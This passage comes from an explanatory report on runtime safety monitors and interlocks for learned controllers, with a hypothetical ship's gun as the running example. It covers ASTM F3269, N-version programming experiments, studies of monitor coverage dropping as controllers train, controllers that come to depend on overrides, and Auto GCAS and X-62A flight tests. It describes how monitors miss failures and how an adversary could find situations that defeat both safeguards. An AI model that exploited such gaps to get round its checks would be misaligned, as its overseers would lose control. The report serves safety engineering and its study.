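If braking is at least 4 and the bearing error is at most 2°, the monitor must act 12.0° before the limit, at 65.0°. The braking allowance shrinks as the barrel slows, so it limits how fast the gun can turn near the mast but not where it can point. The bearing allowance stays at 2° at any speed, so the gun permanently loses the last 2° before the limit.

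This only replaces one assumption with a weaker one. The barrel stays inside the limit as long as braking stays at 4 or above and the sensor error stays within 2°. If a bolt slips and the sensor is off by 10°, the monitor's calculations will be just as precise, but the barrel will end up well inside the zone.

### The aircraft standard, ASTM F3269

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call F3269, turns the Simplex arrangement into requirements. The standards organisation ASTM wrote it for unmanned civil aircraft, not weapons, but the parts apply easily to the gun.

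A *complex function* is anything that developers have not checked to normal aviation standards, such as a learned controller. Four checked parts surround it. An *input manager* tests incoming data, a *safety monitor* detects misbehaviour, a *recovery function* provides a safe command, and a *switch* passes on one command at a time. The designer sets two boundaries. The outer one, the *predefined bounds*, is the limit the machine must never cross (77° for the gun). The inner one, the *trigger threshold*, is where the recovery function takes over. If the machine crosses the outer boundary, the runtime assurance system has failed, even if nobody is hurt.

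The designer has to quantify every delay between the sensor input and the end of the recovery. On the gun, that means both the 50 milliseconds and the braking time. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing frequent switching back and forth.

ASTM uses "coverage" in a different sense, for the set of operating conditions in which both detection and recovery work:

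$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

The set $D_{RF_i}$ contains the conditions in which developers have assured that recovery function $i$ keeps the machine safe, and $D_{M_j}$ contains those in which monitor $j$ reliably detects trouble. Suppose the gun's monitor works at any angle of roll, but engineers have shown that the brake works only up to 20°. Coverage then ends at 20°, and the standard prohibits using the system beyond that. A drone operator can wait for better weather, but a ship under missile attack in a storm can't, so a navy that adopted the rule would have to test the brake in heavier seas or decide beforehand who may break the rule.

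According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the 2021 edition of the standard, the four parts surrounding the learned controller must meet the assurance level required for the controller's job, but the controller itself does not have to. Developers can then upgrade the controller after certification with few changes to the approval, which is convenient for software that needs frequent retraining. However, the standard warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

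F3269 is weaker on independence because it recommends partitioning but does not require it. The input manager has to check all data for consistency, and ASTM gives the example of rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. The bearings from the ship's misaligned radar would pass that test. Comparing them with the helicopter's radio reports could reveal the error, but the standard leaves designers to think of that check themselves.

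### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee depends on four assumptions: the model of the machine is correct, the monitor's estimate of the machine's state is accurate, the actuator is strong enough, and the computer finishes in time. Engineers can test most of these directly on a gun.

Testers can check the model by swinging the barrel at different speeds and comparing its movement with the prediction. They also need to know how far the movement can differ from the prediction in bad weather or with a worn gearbox, which a test in harbour will not show.

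If the motor loses power while the barrel is turning, it cannot carry out the filter's braking command, even if the command is correct. A spring-loaded brake that closes when the power fails would solve this. Even without an electrical fault, the motor may overheat and brake less strongly if the controller keeps reversing the barrel to follow a weaving missile. The filter should therefore base its calculations on the braking a hot motor can deliver.

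The filter has to be fast because it solves its optimisation again at every step. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) measured how long this takes on four processors for use in space, which are typically slower than modern ones. The learned controllers were small neural networks for a task in which one spacecraft inspects another. The filter enforced six barrier functions, including one for braking distance much like the gun's. The network and the fastest version of the filter together produced a safe command in under 20 milliseconds, and most of the other versions took well under a second.

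A barrel turning at 1 radian per second moves 1.1° in 20 milliseconds but 57° in a second, so a filter fast enough for a spacecraft may be too slow for a gun. The filter's slowest calculation matters more than its average one. The system needs a default that requires no calculation, such as full braking, for when the filter misses its deadline. The barrel also moves up to 0.6° between calculations at 100 steps a second, and the designer has to add that movement to the margin.

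### Why shared perception is the hardest assumption

For the mast, the true state is just the barrel's angle and speed. A second position sensor can confirm the angle, and a technician can check both sensors against a surveyed mark. For the helicopter or a fishing boat, the state also includes the positions of other objects, and accurate knowledge of those positions is much harder to guarantee.

A position sensor has a largest likely error, which the designer can put into the formula as $\varepsilon$. Perception can fail in ways that have no such limit. If the gun's camera software does not recognise a fishing boat, it reports no position for the boat, and no margin around the known objects will protect it. An interlock that uses the same software as the controller will miss the boat whenever the controller does.

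Bloomfield and Rushby consider it possible to assure a guard that keeps a drone inside a block of airspace, but not the guard on a self-driving car. A conventional navigation system can detect whether the drone is near the edge, and a conventional autopilot can turn it back. The car's guard needs information about other vehicles, pedestrians, signs and road layout, which usually comes from learned perception.

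An interlock can avoid sharing the controller's picture by using separate sensors, which works well when they can be simpler than a camera. The helicopter's radio reports its position, so the interlock does not have to recognise a helicopter. But a fishing boat may have no such radio, and an interlock that looks for it with a second camera will probably need a second learned program. Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider this any easier to assure than a shared picture, because the interlock's picture could be the wrong one. They prefer to combine both programs' results into a single picture, though they claim only weak assurance for it. This would make a missed boat less likely, but the controller and the interlock would again share a picture, including any mistake in combining the results.

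Simpler checks require less sophisticated perception. A self-driving car has to classify an object to predict how it will move, but its guard could keep the same generous distance from every object. The gun's interlock could likewise block fire whenever its own radar detected anything near the line of fire other than the target, whether it was a boat, a bird or a burst of spray.

That would cause many false alarms. Suppose a friendly boat or aircraft is in the way in one burst out of 1,000, and spray or debris triggers the check in one out of 20. As in the voting example, a hit on a friendly unit kills three people, and during a missile attack each blocked burst costs one life on average. Per burst, the check then saves $0.001 \times 3 = 0.003$ lives and costs about $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, so it does about 17 times more harm than good. In an exercise, a blocked burst costs nobody's life,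 and the same check is clearly worth having. (All these rates are illustrative.)

A simple check may also miss hazards its designers did not have in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which cars' automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions, but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

One compromise is to have several simple guards and choose one to suit the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this for cars, with one guard for traffic and another for motorways. The ship could choose its guard by satellite position, blocking all fire in harbour and using the crude radar check in coastal waters. At sea, the interlock might rely on the helicopter's radio alone. This selection would need no learned software, though it would be wrong if someone jammed or faked the satellite signal.

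It may be easier to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle bus on its own track does not need to recognise pedestrians. A navy could similarly limit automatic fire to a sector of sea that it has closed to other traffic. This makes the interlock's job much simpler, but it depends on everyone knowing about the closure and obeying it. A ship in a busy strait may also have no such sector.

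Where a direct measurement exists, separate sensors are the best of these remedies because they remove a shared cause of failure with few drawbacks. Crude checks are worth adding when a false alarm does little harm. Neither gives an unannounced boat during a missile attack anything close to the guarantee that the braking formula gives the mast.

### Rules that an interlock can express

A barrier function needs a rule written as an inequality, such as "the train angle is at most 77°". Hobbs and colleagues write all their safety constraints this way. Nagarajan and colleagues list limits that runtime assurance can enforce on a drone, including flight time, altitude, speed and area of operation. A weapon's interlock can enforce similar rules if it can measure the quantities in them.

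| Rule | What the interlock compares | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The measured angle with a stored outline | The outline omits a new crane |
| Area | The weapon's position with a boundary on a map | Someone has jammed or faked the position signal |
| Time | A clock with the start and end of the permission | The clock is slow |
| Authorisation | A code from the officer's panel with the expected one | The officer misunderstood the situation |

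"Do not attack civilians" does not fit this form, because no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian. That can depend on what a person is doing and even on what they intend. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender. Two people who look identical on camera, each carrying something long over one shoulder, may therefore differ in legal status.

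A developer could train a classifier to estimate the probability that a person is a civilian and have the interlock block any attack if the estimate is above 1%. The interlock would then depend on learned perception, which may be wrong in the same situations as the controller's choice of target. A technician could easily check that the interlock compares the estimate with the threshold correctly, but this would not establish that the estimate is accurate.

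Designers can instead replace the judgement with something measurable. For example, an interlock could keep a warhead from arming within 200 m of any residential building on a map. That rule would have applied beside the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, if the drone could determine its position without its cameras. But the person who drew the map would already have made the important judgement, and the rule would not protect a family camping in a field. It would also block some lawful attacks, which gives commanders a reason to reduce the distance.

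For the ship's gun, target speed is a useful substitute for identifying the target. If the interlock refuses any target that its own radar measures at less than 200 m/s, the controller cannot target a fishing boat or a helicopter, however badly it misreads the camera image. The rule would still allow fire on an airliner at cruising speed, and it would block fire on a slow attack drone. It also would not protect a boat behind a targeted missile, because the interlock checks only the target's speed.

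## Experiments on whether a monitor stays effective as the controller learns

The braking formula keeps the gun's barrel away from the mast whatever the controller commands. An interlock that protects a boat or a helicopter usually blocks only some of the controller's mistakes, and engineers need experiments to find out which ones it misses. The best-known early experiment on joint failures studied something close to a weapon interlock, though it involved no machine learning.

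### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a hypothetical anti-missile system, in which the launch button is normally locked. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to unlock the button.

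The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted any discrepancy as a failure, even if it would not have changed the launch decision.

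The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. In fact they did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The usual test divides the excess by the spread that chance alone would produce:

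$$z = \frac{1255 - 126}{\sqrt{126}} \approx 100$$

A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Some pairs failed together much more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them, although less than one joint failure would be expected if the two failed independently. The Irvine program was right on 99.9% of all inputs, but as a check on the Virginia program it would have caught none of the failures, a coverage of zero. Another pair failed together 15 times, compared with the 11 expected under independence.

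To decide whether three radar echoes lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0° or 180°. Some programmers made the same mistake of forgetting one of the two cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did.

### The dispute over the result

Engineers call this method *N-version programming*. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of its main advocates, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They called the programming process "casual", the problem too small and the acceptance tests inadequate. They also cited a UCLA experiment with a stricter process. Programmers in that experiment removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

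Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not measure joint failures. Many of the faults that made their programs fail together looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. They could find no evidence that the UCLA experiment had tested independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested independence with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and also rejected it.

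The critics were right that the experiment was small. It covered one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had worked in the field for less than a year. But inexperience doesn't fully explain the shared faults, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem, and said they did not know whether the result applied to other problems.

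Using extra versions still reduced failures. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 0.004%, a rate about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been more than 600 times lower than the average program's.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail.

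### Counting the joint failures of learned programs

Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made it much cheaper, and that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than the students' programs did.

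Designers can apply Knight and Leveson's method to two learned programs by running both on the same inputs and comparing the number of joint failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. They need to test the particular pair they intend to use, because failures in the students' pairs ranged from nearly independent to completely overlapping.

Counting joint failures is often easier for learned programs because they fail more often. In the earlier example of the ship's gun, each of two camera programs wrongly classified the line of fire as clear in about 0.6% of situations with the mast in the way. In 10,000 such situations, we would expect about 0.4 joint failures if the programs failed independently, but about 25 if both tend to fail in low sun. Collecting 10,000 images that represent what the ship will encounter is harder. If none shows a low sun behind the mast,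 the two programs' failures will look nearly independent.

### A car that improved while its monitor stayed the same

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*) tested whether a monitor's coverage falls as the controller learns, which the theory allows. Their controller was a neural network that drove a car through a simulated city. The monitor was a hand-written program that used a laser scanner and shared no sensor with the controller. It compared two successive scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if a collision was close.

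The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the controller's recorded actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This restriction ensured that the monitor was tested on exactly the same hazard, because a false alarm early in the trip might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

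The table compares the second and fifth stages, the two at which the controller was safest on its own. The number of crashes prevented can be calculated from the other figures.

| Traffic | Stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes prevented per km | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.380 | 0.120 |
| Default | 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.165 | 0.125 |
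| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.517 | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.306 | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, crashes fell 26% from stage 2 to stage 5 when the controller drove alone, but rose 18% when the car also had the monitor.

This happened because training mostly removed mistakes the monitor could already handle. In default traffic, crashes without the monitor fell by 0.21 per km, but crashes the monitor could not prevent barely changed. With twice as many vehicles, crashes the monitor could not prevent rose by about 0.03 per km, so the controller had started making more of the mistakes that the monitor could not handle.

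An engineer who assumed that coverage stayed at its stage 2 level would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km at stage 5, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

Training did not always have this effect. Between stages 1 and 2, the controller's crash rate in default traffic nearly halved while coverage stayed at 0.76. At all four levels of traffic, the car with the monitor was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. The monitor prevented more than half of the crashes at every stage, so having its own sensor was still worthwhile.

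These figures would not apply to a real car. Even at stage 5, the controller alone crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic. Terrosi and colleagues stopped training early to have enough crashes to count. They took all five versions from one training run, and another run might have produced a different pattern. They present their results as proof that the problem can occur and make no claim about how common it is.

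They also excluded accidents caused by the monitor, such as a rear-end collision after a car brakes suddenly. The false alarm rate doubled between stages 1 and 5 in the two settings with extra vehicles, so including such accidents might have made the later versions look worse.

Their practical conclusion is that developers should assess the controller and the monitor together whenever the controller changes. This is much more work than testing each separately and affects how a navy would approve a gun whose controller has been retrained.

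### When controllers come to rely on an override

Terrosi and colleagues used their monitor to test controllers, not to train them. Developers often leave an override on during training so that the machine doesn't damage itself, but the controller may then never learn to stay safe without it. Suppose training rewards the controller of the ship's gun for following a missile. If the controller swings the barrel towards the mast at full speed and the override brakes just in time, the controller gets the same reward as if it had braked itself.

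To find out how often this happens, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers in simulation for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They used 88 set-ups, with ten random starting points for training in each. The controllers had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In the docking task, the override enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. The researchers tested each controller with and without the override, and called it dependent if it performed significantly worse without the override.

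In the experiments, controllers sometimes became dependent. Within a single set-up, only some random starting points led to dependence. These are the average results for two-dimensional docking, with one of the two training algorithms and a Simplex override that simulated the backup's path.

| Training | Docked with the override | Docked without it |
|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
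| No override, penalty for breaking a safety limit | 91% | 93% |
| Override, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Override, penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |

Controllers that had never trained with an override fell from 73% to 27%, almost as far as the fall from 92% to 34% that Hamilton and colleagues treat as clear evidence of dependence. Neither group received a penalty for speeding, so neither had much reason to learn to slow down. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that dependence can form only if a controller trains with an override, at least if a drop in performance is the test for dependence.

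Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. When the override was a filter that made the smallest safe change, controllers trained with the filter but without penalties docked 96% of the time with it and 23% without it. Controllers trained with neither the filter nor penalties docked 37% of the time without the filter, so training with it seems to have made controllers worse on their own. In the pendulum task, one method recorded the override's commands as if the controller had chosen them. Without the override, controllers trained this way with one of the training algorithms let the pendulum fall after an average of 65 steps out of 200, while normally trained controllers kept it up for all 200.

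Success rates can also hide a controller's dependence on an override. Controllers trained with a different Simplex override and no penalties docked 85% of the time with it and 83% without it, but without it they broke a safety limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Controllers that had been penalized for each intervention did so on about one step in 565. A navy that tested its gun controller without the interlock would likewise need to count hazardous requests as well as missiles hit.

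### Filters with and without penalties

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, made a cleaner comparison on a simpler task, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They tested each type of controller in 1,000 random environments. A controller trained with a filter but no penalty succeeded 98.8% of the time when tested with the filter and 38.7% when tested without it. A controller trained with neither succeeded 51.4% of the time when tested without a filter.

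The best training method combined the filter with a penalty that grew with the size of the filter's correction. The resulting controller succeeded 99.0% of the time with the filter and 92.7% without it. The penalty accounted for most of this success, since a controller trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9%.

These results also show why high coverage can be misleading. If every unsuccessful run counts as a failure, the filter prevented about 98% of failures by the controller trained without a penalty, but only about 86% of failures by the controller trained with one. The controller trained with a penalty was still slightly more successful when combined with the filter, because it failed much less often on its own.

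Yang and colleagues wanted controllers that could work without a filter, partly because a filter adds computation and depends on uncertain sensor estimates. They used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. A gun should still keep its interlock even if its controller has learned to avoid the mast, because removing the filter from the best controller in the simulated task increased failures from 1.0% to 7.3%.

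### Keeping the same filter after training

A controller that relies on a filter may be acceptable if the filter is always there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this reliance does not reduce the controller's final performance. The paper treats the filter as part of the controller's environment. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe command and leaves safe ones unchanged, so the controller can still learn any safe way of doing the task, including the best one.

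The proof requires a perfect filter that doesn't change over time, and the same filter has to stay on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence (2026)*, on training robots for a competitive game, also says that using the same filter is "critical". During training, its controllers learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

Other recent experiments support training with a filter but give less evidence about whether the controller comes to depend on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning (2025)*, a filter corrected the planned path of a drifting car less and less as training continued. This suggests that the car's controller was learning to stay within the limits, but it doesn't show how the controller would drive without the filter. In *Learning When to Act (2026)*, controllers without the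 override and its penalty did worse on all three tasks. The researchers removed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

*FAITH (2026)* also trains the filter, using stored experience that includes earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe situations so that the filter does not forget them when the controller changes. This might reduce the loss of coverage that Terrosi and colleagues observed, but it gives up the simple interlock that engineers can check. If the filter and the controller also learn in the same simulator, an error in the simulation can cause errors in both.

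The condition of "the same filter" is hard to meet for the ship's gun. The navy might move the controller to a ship with a different mast, widen the no-fire zone after an accident, or replace the interlock's computer with a slower one. Even if the controller had learned exactly when the old filter would brake, the new one could brake at different times. The new interlock might still stop every shot at the mast, but the controller could waste seconds during an attack on requests that the interlock blocks.

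### What applies to the ship's gun

None of these researchers tested a weapon. Knight and Leveson's launch program comes closest, but it was hand-written software for a hypothetical system. The experiments are good evidence that these problems can occur, but we can't use their numbers to predict how often a weapon would have them.

A cam that blocks every shot at the mast will still do so after the controller is retrained, but an interlock that detects boats could block a smaller share of dangerous shots. This could happen, for instance, if more of the retrained controller's dangerous shots pass near small wooden boats that the interlock's radar hardly detects.

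A controller's dependence on the interlock can matter even if the cam design is perfect, because the hardware can break. Suppose a fault disables the interlock for ten hours before the crew's next test. A controller that makes a hazardous request once every 1,000 hours on average has about a 1% chance of making one in that time, while one that has learned to leave safety to the interlock, and makes such a request every hour, will almost certainly make one. The crew could test the interlock more often, but it would be better to train the controller not to make the requests.

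The obvious way to do that is to penalise the controller whenever the interlock acts, but this could reduce the interlock's coverage. The controller would be penalised for a shot that the interlock blocks but not for one that it wrongly allows, so training would discourage only the mistakes that the interlock already catches. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alerts in training would make the loss of coverage worse, but leave the question to future work.

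Developers can avoid this problem by training the controller in a simulator, which contains the true position of every boat. They can then penalise each shot that would hit a boat, whether or not the interlock would have blocked it. A similar penalty for breaking safety limits was among the most effective methods in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments. The penalty works only for hazards that the developers put into the simulator, so a controller trained without wooden boats would get no penalty for firing at one.

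Overrides also have worse consequences in combat than in most of these experiments, so an experiment for the gun would have to count both the needed shots the interlock blocks and the dangerous shots it allows.

The largest difference may be that a weapon system faces an enemy. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and Terrosi and colleagues randomised their routes and traffic, so a situation that defeated both safeguards came up only by chance. An enemy who discovers such a situation can create it deliberately, for example by sending missiles in low over a fishing fleet. A failure of both safeguards that occurs once in a million random tests could then occur in every attack.

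## Flight tests and service records of automatic overrides

Most of the overrides in those experiments ran in simulation, but fighter aircraft have carried one in service since 2014. The *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot, who is the unchecked controller in this case, when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and the F-35.

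### How Auto GCAS decides to pull up

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain database. It scans the stored terrain around the aircraft's current and projected positions and starts a recovery at the last instant that still avoids a collision. The system first warns the pilot, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). If the pilot doesn't respond, it turns the aircraft and pulls up.

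Suppose an F-16 dives at an angle $\gamma$ of 30° and a speed $v$ of 250 m/s. It needs a time $t$ of one second to roll upright, then pulls up along an arc with an acceleration $a$ of 39 m/s², about four times gravity (all illustrative figures). The height it loses is

$$vt\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\gamma) \approx 125 + 215 = 340 \text{ m}$$

Over flat ground, the system therefore has to act at 340 m, 2.7 seconds before impact. The aircraft also travels about a kilometre forward during the recovery, so if the ground there is 100 m higher, the system has to act 100 m higher too.

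The developers gave Auto GCAS three aims in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground comes last because an unnecessary pull-up could hit another aircraft in the formation, and pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting their low passes. In the example, adding a 100 m margin for map errors would make the system interrupt any similar dive that the pilot meant to pull out of between 440 m and 340 m. Waiting until the last instant to pull up avoids most such conflicts.

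This order of priorities would not suit the interlock on the ship's gun. When Auto GCAS has doubtful data, doing no harm usually means leaving control with the pilot, who is probably conscious. If the gun's interlock also left control where it was when its data were doubtful, the learned controller could fire unchecked.

Auto GCAS switches to a backup manoeuvre instead of adjusting the pilot's commands. It returns control once the aircraft is safe (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*). The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog. On an aircraft with a learned controller, designers would have to prevent the controller from using that override.

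### Aircraft and pilots saved

By the end of development testing in 2010, Auto GCAS had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. Testers chose the dives, so the pull-ups were not a random sample of emergencies. A real emergency might involve a broken sensor or a manoeuvre that nobody had tried. If the sample had been random, the same calculation as for the fuzes would put the failure rate below about one in 560, with 95% confidence.

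The Air Force had confirmed four saves by mid-2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory put the total at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a save in July 2020, and Castrejon reported 12 aircraft and 13 lives in June 2023, which appears to be the latest official count. In an April photo caption in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, Teichmann (2026) says that work to expand and upgrade the system is under way but gives no new total. A Lockheed Martin executive still cited "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft" in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

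Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the survivors, a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high acceleration. Such cases are fairly convincing because the system acts so late. In the example above, an unconscious pilot would have had less than three seconds to wake up and recover.

Neither of the laboratory's accounts lists crashes into the ground by aircraft fitted with the system, so they aren't enough to calculate its coverage. Twelve saves would mean 100% coverage if there were no such crashes, but 75% if there were four. The accounts also omit the number of false activations in service. Castrejon mentions a low-level F-35C flight through West Virginia in 2019 to check that the system gave no false warnings, but doesn't report the result.

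Kevin Price, a fighter expert at the laboratory and a former F-16 pilot, says Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the US Air Force's F-16 Block 40/50 aircraft. He works for the organisation that developed the system, but it has recovered a dozen aircraft, which makes his claim plausible.

### A missing system and a shared computer

Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea on 6 January 2026, but it had not yet fitted Auto GCAS, so the loss was not a failure of that system. Engineers had to adapt Auto GCAS, which was designed for digital flight controls, because the jets' controls are partly analogue. The United States released new flight-control software in July, and the two sides were still testing it in October, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

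Auto GCAS is meant for incidents like one that happened a month before the crash. On 8 December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16V pilot lost consciousness and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. The pilot woke after repeated radio calls from another pilot and landed safely.

It is less clear whether Auto GCAS would have prevented the January crash. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that people should not blame the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system gets data from the aircraft's modular mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed. This would be a common-cause failure, since the same fault could also leave the pilot without information needed to fly safely.

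Even so, Auto GCAS is unusually independent of the pilot. The laboratory attributes collisions with the ground to loss of consciousness, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and too many tasks at once. None of these affects a GPS receiver or a stored map. A learned controller, however, might well use the same receiver and map as the override. If the GPS position were 2 km off, the controller could steer towards a hill while the override calculated that the way was clear. An override that works well with a pilot may therefore be much less independent of a learned controller, even if its code stays the same.

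### Why aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground

The ground is a relatively easy hazard to guard against because it is fixed, mapped and incapable of deception, though an enemy can jam GPS. In this respect Auto GCAS resembles the cam that keeps the ship's gun from firing at the mast. Automatic avoidance of other aircraft is more like protecting the helicopter, and the same laboratory has found it harder to put into service.

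The laboratory's *Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System* (Auto ICAS) adds protection against mid-air collisions. The laboratory demonstrated it in flight in 2017. In service, aircraft need a fast, encrypted data link to exchange their positions and speeds, and the link used in the tests was unsuitable. The laboratory considered the system otherwise ready.

Collisions with the ground account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to the laboratory's summary of Air Force data. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of losses. If an override prevented every ground collision, mid-air collisions would make up almost half of the remaining losses. The Office of the Secretary of Defense projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 across the F-16 and F-35 fleets, though this is a forecast, while the Auto GCAS figure is a count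 of actual saves.

### Trained software flies the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Early agents (programs that control the aircraft) came from the Air Force Research Laboratory's AACO programme and the research agency DARPA's ACE programme. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 an agent flew the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet.

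The agents flew under two safeguards. The first was a monitor that set tighter limits than the aircraft's real ones, such as its maximum speed, creating what Kerianne Hobbs of the laboratory called a "sandbox". If an agent left the sandbox, a human took control, whereas in Auto GCAS a program takes over from a person. The second safeguard was a safety pilot, who also served as the monitor's backup. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that every test flight carries a safety pilot.

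The monitor made retraining easier. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that, according to an AACO official, the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. That makes sense for a speed limit, which applies to any agent. In 2023, Hobbs hoped to add a limit that would keep an agent inside an area on a map. Avoiding another aircraft depends more on the pilot's judgement, and an updated agent could get too close in a way the pilot had not seen.

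More recent tests used agents for combat tasks. In Have Remy, a project with students at the Air Force Test Pilot School, Lockheed Martin trained an agent to evade missiles. The agent learned from billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). The students then flew it through more than 100 test points. Defence Industry Europe reports that they also gave feedback on algorithms that measured how closely the flights matched the simulation. A monitor based on such algorithms could warn that an agent was outside its training conditions, but it would not by itself show that the agent's next command was safe.

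In April 2026 the school ran two further programmes. In HAVE HEAT, an agent used live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. In HAVE HOLIDAYS, another company's agent flew under safety rules that enforced its operating limits, according to Kohler, who writes for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing. HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to interlocks, but the intercepts received more attention.

The Air Force said that HAVE HEAT included multiple intercepts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* attributes the more precise figure of 27 intercepts in eight flights to Lockheed Martin (2026). Even if all 27 succeeded, with no failed attempts, and the conditions were representative, the testers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 10%.

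It would be more useful to know how often the safeguards intervened. New Atlas reports the number of intercepts but not how often the safety pilot took over, and Castrejon describes the sandbox without saying how often an agent left it. The aircraft would be intact after 30 flights with no interventions or 30 flights with 20 timely ones, but only the second record would provide some evidence about the safeguards as well as the agent.

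### A drone that imitated a spacecraft

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks in simulation to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on its surface. They then used a small drone in a cage to imitate the inspecting spacecraft. In the main set-ups, 1 m in the cage represented 65 m in space.

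A filter changed the networks' commands as little as possible to keep them within six limits. One limit kept the centres of the two spacecraft at least 10 m apart, and the others restricted speed and maximum distance. The researchers trained the networks without the filter, so the networks had not learned to rely on it.

The researchers first ran each experiment with the controller and filter using the position of a simulated spacecraft, which a drone tried to follow. They then repeated three of the experiments using the drone's own position, measured by motion-capture cameras. One of the three used a conventional controller designed to cause a collision.

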